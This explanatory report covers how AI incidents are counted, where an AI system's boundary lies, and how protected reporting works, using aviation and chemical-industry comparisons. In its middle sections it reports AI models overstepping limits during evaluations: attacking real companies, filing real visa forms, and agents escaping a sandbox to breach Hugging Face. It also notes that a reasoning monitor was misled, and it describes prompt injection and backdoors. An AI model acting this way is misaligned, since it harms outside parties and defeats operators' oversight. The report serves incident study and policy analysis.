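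The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. News about a death may continue for years, through a lawsuit, a trial and a settlement, and each stage can produce a new entry. The monitor also picks up "composite" stories, which describe a pattern or a danger without a single identifiable event. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, editors attach later articles to the original incident. They sometimes also combine several related events under one title, which lowers the count.

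Duplicates and composite stories can greatly inflate incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the American entries in the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A language model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The figure for 2025 can therefore be 3, 12, 77 or more than 100,000, depending on the source and on whether one counts entries, people or conversations.

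### One fault, 1,000 users

A simpler, invented case shows the same problem. A fault makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous combination of medicines to 1,000 users. Forty follow the advice and spend three days in hospital. Two of them talk to newspapers, whose articles appear three weeks apart.

| Scheme | Likely count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1 incident with 1 variant, or 2 incidents | Same system, cause and harm, but editors may separate the cases |
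| OECD monitor | 2 incidents, or 1 | The articles are more than four days apart, but the software may still merge them |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1 or 2 | Either the fault or each patient's case could be the event that became public |
| Agent Incident Registry | 0 | The chatbot only wrote text and used no tools |
| Compulsory reporting with ICAO's injury threshold | 40 | Each patient spent more than 48 hours in hospital |
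| Compulsory reporting of anything that could endanger a person, as in Europe | Up to 1,000 | Each answer could have caused harm |

The last two rows show what would happen if aviation's thresholds applied to conversations. Aviation counts repeated failures separately, so two crashes caused by the same faulty part are two accidents. A chemical company would probably choose a different unit. If one leak put 40 people in hospital, API would count one Tier 1 event and record the injuries as part of the event's severity.

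Both approaches make sense in their own industries. Even when two identical aircraft crash, each crash has its own crew, weather and maintenance history, so investigators can learn something new from the second one. The thousandth copy of a chatbot's answer adds much less. An engineer who wants to repair the fault needs only one record, and 1,000 would be a nuisance. But a health ministry would care most about the 40 patients, and the databases would miss 38 of them.

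A record could satisfy both if it had separate fields for the fault, the number of people who received the advice and the number harmed. The editors could fill in the fault from newspaper reports. Only the company could find the 1,000 users in its logs, and even it might never learn about all 40 patients.

### Why is there no rate per million uses?

Most AI harms have no exposure figure like an airline's flights or hours flown, because companies rarely publish how much people use their systems. There is also no obvious unit of use. One could count conversations for a chatbot, decisions for a credit-scoring model, and perhaps hours of work for an agent, but these can't be added together.

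Without exposure, a count mixes how much people use a system, how often a use causes harm and what share of the harms somebody reports. In the invented case, suppose the 1,000 bad answers came from 10 million conversations in one year. That makes 4 harms per million conversations, of which 5% reached the news. If the news reports 6 cases the next year instead of 2, any of these changes could be the reason:

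| What changed | Conversations | Harms per million | Share reported | People harmed | Cases in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 4 | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| More people use the chatbot | 30 million | 4 | 5% | 120 | 6 |
| The chatbot gets more dangerous | 10 million | 12 | 5% | 120 | 6 |
| Journalists pay more attention | 10 million | 4 | 15% | 40 | 6 |
| Far more people use a safer chatbot | 60 million | 2 | 5% | 120 | 6 |

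Researchers have tried several substitutes for exposure. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the mileage that companies report to California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, monthly incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that growing use accounts for the number of incidents. However, the evidence for the fall is weak, because chance would produce a trend this strong about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant.

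For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight popular tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. They let each star lose half its weight after two years and used Google searches to adjust for public attention. The raw number of incidents rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted figure had already risen in March 2022. A star doesn't show that anyone used a tool or harmed someone with it, and many commercial tools have no stars. Abraham and colleagues say the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

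Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate for the chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded badly in such conversations. The researchers assumed that other chatbots were similar and combined these figures with estimates of American use:

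| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. The estimates for each year are doubtful because OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, and ordinary ones probably go better. The direction of change is more reliable if the error was similar in both years. But when Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

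The method works worst for deliberate misuse, because scammers don't disclose how many people they try to deceive and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either deepfake scams or cyberattacks.

### What a rising count can show

A new entry can show that a kind of harm has occurred outside a laboratory, which may be reason enough for a developer to test for it. Several similar entries can show that a fix has not worked everywhere. For most kinds of harm, Mengesha and colleagues consider the databases' counts a reasonable lower bound, since under-reporting probably outweighs the duplicates. The counts are a lower bound only if the allegations are true and somebody has checked for composite stories, as the self-harm figures show.

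A rising count doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous, or even that more incidents happened in the latest year. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page featured incident 1690, about a Kansas police officer who used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. A local broadcaster had reported the arrest in October 2022. Plotting incidents by date of entry would place this one four years too late. Plotting them by date of event avoids that error, but the counts for recent years will keep growing as editors add older incidents.

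Counts by company are just as hard to compare. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company may have many recorded incidents because it sells many products, or because editors have tagged its old records more thoroughly. They ask researchers not to present such counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses.

Readers may still take them that way. In early 2026 the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study", according to Abraham and colleagues.

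## What belongs inside the boundary of an AI system?

The tests of connection and control apply to AI unchanged. In the function test, the closest substitute for a chemical release is a harmful output or action. A part then belongs to the system if its failure could cause one, make it worse, or hinder the people who respond.

### The parts of a hospital's AI agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that reads each new scan and moves those that look urgent to the top of the radiologists' list. A developer trained the model and runs it on a cloud company's servers, along with a monitoring program that flags unusual actions by the agent. The hospital wrote the agent's instructions and gave it an account on the records system. Before each update, staff test the agent on a copy of that system filled with invented patients.

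| Part | Connection | Function | Who controls it | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inside | Inside | Developer | Yes, for the developer |
| Monitor | Inside | Inside | Developer | Yes, for the developer |
| Instructions | Inside | Inside | Hospital | Yes, for the hospital |
| Tools and credentials | Inside | Inside | Hospital | Yes, for the hospital |
| Test copy of the records | Outside if sealed off | Inside | Hospital | Only if it isn't sealed off |
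| Radiologists who check the list | Outside | Inside | Hospital | No |
| Cloud servers | Inside | Inside if a fault could change the agent's actions | Cloud company | Only for such faults, and for the cloud company |
| The data centre's power and cooling | Inside | Usually outside | Cloud company | No |
| Payroll software on the hospital's network | Inside | Outside | Hospital | No |

The connection test puts almost everything on the network inside the boundary, including the payroll software. If the agent can reach the internet, the test also includes many of the world's other computers. But it excludes the radiologists, who are the hospital's last protection against a wrongly sorted scan.

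The function test is the most selective of the three and the only one that distinguishes the payroll software from the agent's account. It includes the test copy even when staff have sealed it off, because the seal is a safeguard. If the seal fails, a trial run could change real patients' records.

The control test assigns every part of the system to someone, but it splits the system among three organizations. The hospital can't inspect the model, the developer can't see the patients, and the cloud company may not know that its servers sort scans. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that guidance from the NSA and allied agencies treats outside services as a separate risk because they often support some or all of an AI system's components.

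Power and cooling differ most from their equivalents in a chemical plant. When Arkema's warehouses lost power, the peroxides warmed up and burned. A model that loses power stops running, and an operator may cut the power for that reason. The power supply passes the function test mainly if its failure could stop the monitor while the agent keeps running.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

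In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had acted on real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns exercises that measure how well the company's Claude models can attack computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company whose test environment it was using.

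Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems.
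- An internal research model broke into another company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first review had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Much had gone wrong around the models. According to the July account, nobody had properly checked the routes to the internet before the tests or watched the logs in real time. The instructions set no limits on where a model could search. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that block misuse in its released products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness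 is the software that runs a model during a test.)

In September, Anthropic changed its explanation. It now thought the models had shown two faults of their own: biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

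The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

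They also restarted the internal research model, which had given Anthropic some optimism in July by stopping on its own. It continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

Different models can behave differently in the same surroundings. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates may not hold outside a simulation. The surroundings also mattered, since Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline. An investigator who examined only the model or only the network would have missed one of the causes.

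Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The same fault misled the model and disabled the check on it, just as one damaged cable can cut off both the mains and a backup power supply that shares it.

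All of this information comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

### The practice form that did not load

Later in 2026 Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in which no model had orders to attack anything. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there.

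The model filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Officials had not processed any of them when reviewers discovered them, and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions only a "sensitive form" and names no organisation. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) attributes the detail about visas to a State Department spokesman.

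The model's fault was replacing a practice task with a real one without asking. Outside the model, the practice page was broken, the live web was accessible, and nobody caught the first filing in time to prevent the other 19.

The dummy web page passes the function test because, as long as it worked, it kept the model's test away from real officials. But somebody applying the function test has to think of the failure in advance, as with the flood at Arkema, and before May few engineers would have listed a dummy web page as safety equipment. The connection test would have included the page without any foresight, but it would also have included every other website the model could open, even the State Department's.

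*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat in those tests whatever the model does, but it doesn't correct the model's tendency to look for a substitute, which could reappear when a customer's form fails to load. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says their real-world effects were minimal.

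### The breach of Hugging Face

Anthropic had begun its July review because of a more serious event involving a competitor, OpenAI. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills and had gone looking for the answers.

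According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and the company's other systems. It disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service. An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

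In May, agents had used the same service in unexpected ways to exchange messages, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them.

The outage shows why the boundary matters even before anyone outside a company is harmed. The service was supporting infrastructure, much like a refinery's steam plant. It contained no model, but the sandbox depended on it to keep the agents in. If a company's records describe such an event as a failed software service, a search for AI incidents will miss it.

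OpenAI's view of the cause moved in the same direction as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds task design as a cause, since some of the tasks were difficult and offered no safe exit. Similarly, the model in Anthropic's fourth incident broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A way to give up is part of a model's instructions and tools, so all three tests put it inside the boundary.

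| Incidents | What failed in the model | What failed around it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | It explained away signs that targets were real, or attacked despite them | Open internet connection, no limits on targets, no live monitoring |
| Visa forms | It used the real form when the practice copy failed | Broken practice page, open web access, no check that stopped the repeats |
| Hugging Face breach | It broke the rules of the test to solve hard tasks | Flaw in a shared service, missed warnings, tasks without a safe exit |

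None of these incidents involved a customer using a finished product. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face breach as unsafe, and Anthropic says much the same about its own safeguards and the July incidents. A boundary that included only released products would exclude all three groups of incidents and the period when the models had the least protection. Aviation's definition of an accident covers the period from when someone boards the aircraft, and the equivalent period for AI has to start during training and testing.

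### The AI system as source

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one model and the software that gives it tools. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these agents "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

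In a cybersecurity incident, information or a computer system is the target. In what the agencies call a control incident, the AI system is the source. An event has to meet three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps people in charge. The policies can be implicit.

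The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

One event can belong to both categories. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so a database that collected reports from both would need to link them. Either kind can also occur alone. An agent that makes a payment nobody authorised causes a control incident without hacking anything, and a person who steals customer data from an AI company causes only a cybersecurity incident.

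Of all the AI definitions, this one is closest to the chemical industry's concept of loss of containment, because an agent that oversteps its limits counts even if it never leaves the company's network. But API sets threshold quantities, while the agencies use only the word "significant" and list severity scores as future work.

Hoefer thinks the visa filings look a lot like a control incident, which seems right, though someone could argue that 20 unprocessed forms are not significant. The Opus 4.7 case is difficult for a different reason, because Anthropic had directed the model to attack a company, just not the real one. It probably still qualifies as a control incident, because an exercise without internet access implies a limit on what the model may attack, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

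A control near miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. In a near miss, the agent almost breaks its operator's limits, whether or not it also comes close to causing harm. An agent that does break those limits has caused a control incident, even if nobody is harmed.

This makes some cases hard to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions errors in its sandbox set-up that models used without compromising anything outside the sandboxes. If the models exceeded a limit that their operator had set, even implicitly, these events may already be control incidents. An open connection that staff close before any model uses it is a clearer near miss.

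### When an attacker gives the instructions

The agencies treat an attacker's instructions like an operator's. In a prompt injection, for example, someone might hide a command in a web page that makes an agent reading the page send private files to a stranger. The agencies regard the agent's action as instructed. They take the same view of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted, and they count neither prompt injection nor a backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

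Knowing whether an agent was following a planted command helps engineers choose a remedy. If it was, they need better filters and stricter permissions, but if it overstepped its limits without one, they may have to change its training. ICAO may exclude assaults for a similar reason, since one passenger hitting another reveals little about the aircraft.

But the two events can look identical at first, and an investigator may need days to find the planted text, if it still exists. They may also share a cause, because in both cases somebody gave the agent access to files it didn't need. A database that accepts only control incidents would exclude some of the evidence about that mistake. It would do better to accept both and record who directed the action, with "unknown" as an option.

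It is unclear how many cases the exclusion affects. Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, told a NIST workshop that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. That sample ends before companies gave agents wide access to email and files, which gave attackers more places to hide commands.

At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a broader division in *AI Incident Management*. They separate incidents in which the AI system is the object of an attack, such as prompt injection or model theft, from those in which it is the subject, because its misuse or malfunction caused harm. The second category includes a criminal using a chatbot to plan a fraud and a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Neither would usually be a control incident, since the criminal instructed the first chatbot and the other may not have broken any of its operator's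 controls. The October definition therefore covers only a small part of what AI incident databases record, although it also includes events without harm that most of them leave out.

### A power cut at the hospital

In the hospital example, suppose a storm cuts the power to the data centre. The agent stops, new scans stay in order of arrival, and a patient with a brain bleed waits three hours.

This is not a control incident, because the agent took no action, or an attack on an AI system, because nobody interfered with the system. Editors of the AI Incident Database would compare the event with what would have happened at a hospital without AI. The scans there would also have stayed in order of arrival, so the harm would probably have happened in much the same way. The power supply remains outside the boundary.

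Now suppose the hospital had relied on the agent for two years and had dismissed the nurse who used to pick out urgent scans. If it had never adopted the AI system, the nurse would still have been there, and the patient would probably have waited a few minutes. The hazard is therefore the loss of the service, and whatever keeps the service running passes the function test. That puts the power supply inside the boundary, unless the hospital has a backup that works, such as another nurse who still knows how to sort scans.

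The same cable can therefore be inside the boundary at one hospital and outside it at another. A hospital could avoid this difficulty by reporting the lost service, as European air traffic services do. For example, it could report that urgent scans went unsorted for three hours. Investigators could then decide whether the loss was an AI incident.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is something like a literal loss of containment. Raunak and Cihon would record the theft as a cybersecurity incident with the AI system as its object, and as a control incident only if an AI agent had copied the weights out on its own initiative. The AI Incident Database would at most list the theft as an issue until somebody used the model to cause harm.

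The control test can mislead when something escapes from a facility. OSHA's limit, the point where a utility leaves the employer's control, applies to what flows into a plant. A chlorine leak that drifts off site is still the plant's incident. Likewise, the theft of a model is the developer's incident, because the developer controlled the locks, passwords and staff that failed.

The thief's later use of the model is harder to classify. The developer can't see it, stop it or read the logs. If a fraud committed with the stolen model is discovered two years later, a database should give it its own record and link it to the theft, because the two events have different causes and need different remedies.

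### A released model in a stranger's hands

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run the models. Suppose a stranger downloads one, trains it to ignore its safety rules, connects it to an email account and uses it to blackmail people.

Under the connection test, the developer's boundary ends at the download, because no cable links the developer to the stranger's computer. The boundary falls in the same place under the control test. If OSHA's limit applied to models, everything after the download would be outside the boundary.

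Only the function test still includes the developer. The model's ability to write convincing threats came from its training, and how easily the stranger removed the safety rules may have depended on how the developer built them in. The developer also decided to publish the weights while it still had full control of the model. An investigator who traced the incident back only to the download would have no reason to examine any of this.

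But the developer can't recall the copies afterwards, repair them or switch them off, and it may learn about the blackmail from a newspaper. It couldn't fulfil a duty to monitor every copy. The pesticide schemes that Wei and Heim studied are a better comparison than a chemical plant, because they follow a product after it has left the maker.

The federal definition gives little help because the stranger is now the operator, and a model that blackmails people on the operator's instructions has not caused a control incident. If the model oversteps those instructions, the event qualifies, but the person best placed to report it is the stranger, who would have to admit to blackmail.

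Raunak and Cihon mention a case even further from the developer, in which someone trains a new, uncensored model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. The new model does not have to contain any of the original weights, though some of its abilities come from the original model. A database can note where those abilities came from, but nobody could reasonably hold the original developer to the same duties for both models.

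Even for ordinary commercial systems, it is not settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent in November, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### How wide should the boundary be?

The case for a wide boundary is that it helps investigators find more causes. In each of the three groups of incidents, something outside the model had to fail before the model could reach a real system. Parts outside the model are also often quicker to repair. Anthropic could cut off web access immediately, but when it searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning, it did not find a definitive root cause.

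The argument for a narrow boundary is that a broad one could turn almost any computer fault into an AI incident. Companies now build AI into email, accounting and customer service, so under the connection test a broken router in an office with an AI assistant would qualify. The number of incidents would then rise as companies adopted AI, even if no model failed. According to TechInformed, the guidance from the NSA and its allies says that most risks to AI infrastructure and hardware resemble those of conventional computing, for which reporting channels already exist.

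A wide boundary can also hide the model's part in a failure. In its July account, Anthropic described the network, the partner company and the instructions in detail, and concluded that the failure was mainly operational. It took another six weeks and a set of experiments to show how much the models had contributed. A company under pressure will usually be more comfortable reporting a wrong setting than reckless behavior by a model.

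The two cases concern different decisions, one about which events to include and the other about what to record. A database can use a narrow test for including an event, such as whether a model's output or action contributed to the harm or broke its operator's limits. Its record of that event can then also cover the network, instructions, credentials, monitors and people involved. The database would exclude the broken router and list the broken practice form as a cause of the visa filings.

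This rule would still miss the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests if staff had found it before any model did. No model would have done anything yet, and the fault was an ordinary network error. It matters to AI safety only because blocking the connection was meant to restrain a model. The database therefore also needs to accept failures of safeguards meant to limit what a model can do. API's Tier 3 already includes safeguard failures in chemical plants.

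## Who reports, and what protects them?

A database can record an open connection or a failed safeguard only if someone who knows about it is willing to report it. That person often made the mistake or works for the company that did. US aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years through protected reporting, which offers people who report an event confidentiality, a lighter penalty or both.

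### From a mountain in Virginia to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

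That airline was United. It warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives a slightly different account, in which United had reported the near miss and the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

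The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that this promise was not enough, because pilots and others had misgivings about sending accounts of their own errors to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which can't fine anyone or suspend a licence, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, and Reynard later directed it.

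The FAA helps fund the system, but NASA pays for its director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) says assures independence. The analysts include retired controllers and working pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold a job with the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### How a report loses its name

In NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter, a private pilot describes seeing a pickup truck on the runway while speeding up for take-off. The pilot had no room to stop but lifted off in time. An airport employee had let someone drive onto the runway to look for a hubcap.

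A report like this goes through several steps, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. An identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached. If it describes an urgent danger, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can correct the problem.
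3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. The analysts delete whatever could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. They often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", and AOPA calls "Airport ZZZ" an in-joke among pilots.
6. They combine reports about the same event into one record. The most useful records go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

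After the last step, NASA no longer has any way to tell the FAA who wrote the report. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The analysts keep much of the technical detail. The newsletter with the pickup truck story also includes reports of an MD-11 that pitched down just before an automatic landing and a crew that lost its guidance near Aspen, where the approach was complicated. Readers can learn which aircraft or airport to worry about without learning who was flying.

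NASA says its reporting system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, though it received 8,846 in February 2026 and 9,881 in April. Pilots filed two-thirds of the April reports. Billings counted 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, in 1976.

NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true, and it warns that they are not a representative sample. The reports can therefore reveal a problem but not how common it is.

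### What the FAA gives up

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of protection. Use immunity bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in a case against anyone. Transactional immunity spares the reporter the penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation another way.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies into closed airspace. A controller sees this on radar and tells the FAA, which opens a case. The FAA can use the radar record, but not the pilot's report to NASA, which it never sees. It may still find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if four conditions hold:

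- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the necessary qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

On the first condition, a federal appeals court held in 1982 that an inadvertent act is not the result of a purposeful choice. Misreading a chart would count as inadvertent, but skipping a required check to save time would not. Rotor & Wing International, a helicopter magazine, describes the case as the long-time "gold standard" on this condition.

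In 1979, the FAA narrowed the waiver after a dispute over whether reporters should escape penalties at all. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme. He argues that a system might succeed without waiving penalties, but that it must offer use immunity, which prevents a report from being used against the person who filed it.

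Accidents and crimes get neither protection because, Reynard says, NASA's staff can't put themselves above the law by hiding evidence of either. He also thinks accidents are a poor source of candid testimony, because pilots often die in them and survivors may face ruinous lawsuits if they admit a mistake. After a near miss, the pilot is alive and usually nobody has a reason to sue.

Aviation protects reporters best when the event caused little harm. AI incident databases contain mostly alleged harms, so a reporting system copied from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would exclude many of them.

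### When the company is the reporter

At a chemical plant, the company usually files the report, and it may have more to lose than a pilot. Regulators can fine it, neighbours can sue it, and competitors may learn how it makes its products.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects reporters by removing the strip that identifies them from each report and returning it to them. This wouldn't keep a chemical company anonymous, because the details of an accident can identify the company. A reader who learned that a flood had disabled seven refrigerated warehouses of organic peroxides in Texas would know that the plant was Arkema's.

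OSHA's standard requires employers to give incident investigators all the information they need, including trade secrets, but lets employers require them to sign confidentiality agreements. This helps the investigators find the cause but doesn't help an engineer at another company who has the same kind of reactor.

Industry-run sharing fills some of this gap. CCPS, the chemical engineers' safety body, runs an incident database in which participating companies exchange anonymized accounts of their own failures. The public can't read it, which probably makes companies more willing to contribute but excludes people who live near the plants. The database also relies on each company to decide what to share.

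Pilots can also report to a programme at their own airline, with limited immunity from the FAA, and the airline gets details that might never reach a national system. But NASA warns that fear of liability can distort what people report, and that a company may be tempted to suppress anything that makes it look bad. Other airlines also can't learn from the reports unless the airline shares them, just as TWA's pilots learned nothing from United.

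The protection is also weaker when a company reports its own violations. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) sets out a programme for aircraft manufacturers that do so. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* covers another FAA programme for companies and warns that the agency "need not accept the deal". If the FAA doubts that the company is fit to do its work, it can use the disclosure to shut the company down. A pilot who reports to NASA doesn't run this risk, because the FAA doesn't see the report unless the pilot produces it.

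A leading AI developer is in much the same position as the chemical company, and it too has begun to share information within its industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about exploitable flaws, attempts to get into or manipulate their models, and worrying capabilities. An agent that files a real visa application during a test doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

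### Learning and accountability

The bargain ASRS offers reporters would make little sense if its aim were to punish people. Wei and Heim describe a conflict in incident reporting generally, where helping an industry learn and holding people and companies responsible for harm often require opposite designs. Few people will volunteer reports if these go straight to a regulator that fines the people who send them, but nobody can be held accountable if nobody can find out who was responsible. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

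Aviation separates voluntary reporting from enforcement and mandatory accident notification. NASA states that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor an enforcement system. The FAA uses other evidence to enforce the rules, and operators must notify the NTSB of accidents. Wei and Heim also count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different kinds of staff.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a similar mixture for the United States. Companies would have to report certain incidents, staff and organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report what they had seen. All three channels would collect the same minimum set of facts. Dixon and Frase based this proposal partly on experience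 in healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one advocate suggests compulsory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, with voluntary reports for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, and warns that overly broad reporting requirements could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The forum's members would benefit from this arrangement because they would decide which near misses to report.

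A mixed system can discourage reporting when people can't tell which channel an event belongs to. A pilot can tell fairly easily whether an event was an accident, which NASA's protection doesn't cover, because the law defines the injuries and damage that count. An AI engineer who finds that a chatbot gave dangerous advice may not know whether anyone followed it. If the engineer would lose protection when a user was later hospitalized, they would have a reason to keep quiet until the facts were clear, and by then more people might be hurt.

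A 2014 European aviation regulation tries to combine compulsory reporting with protection for those who report. Pilots and others must report listed occurrences, but employers may not punish staff for what they report. States may not prosecute an inadvertent breach that they know about only from the report, unless criminal law requires it. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

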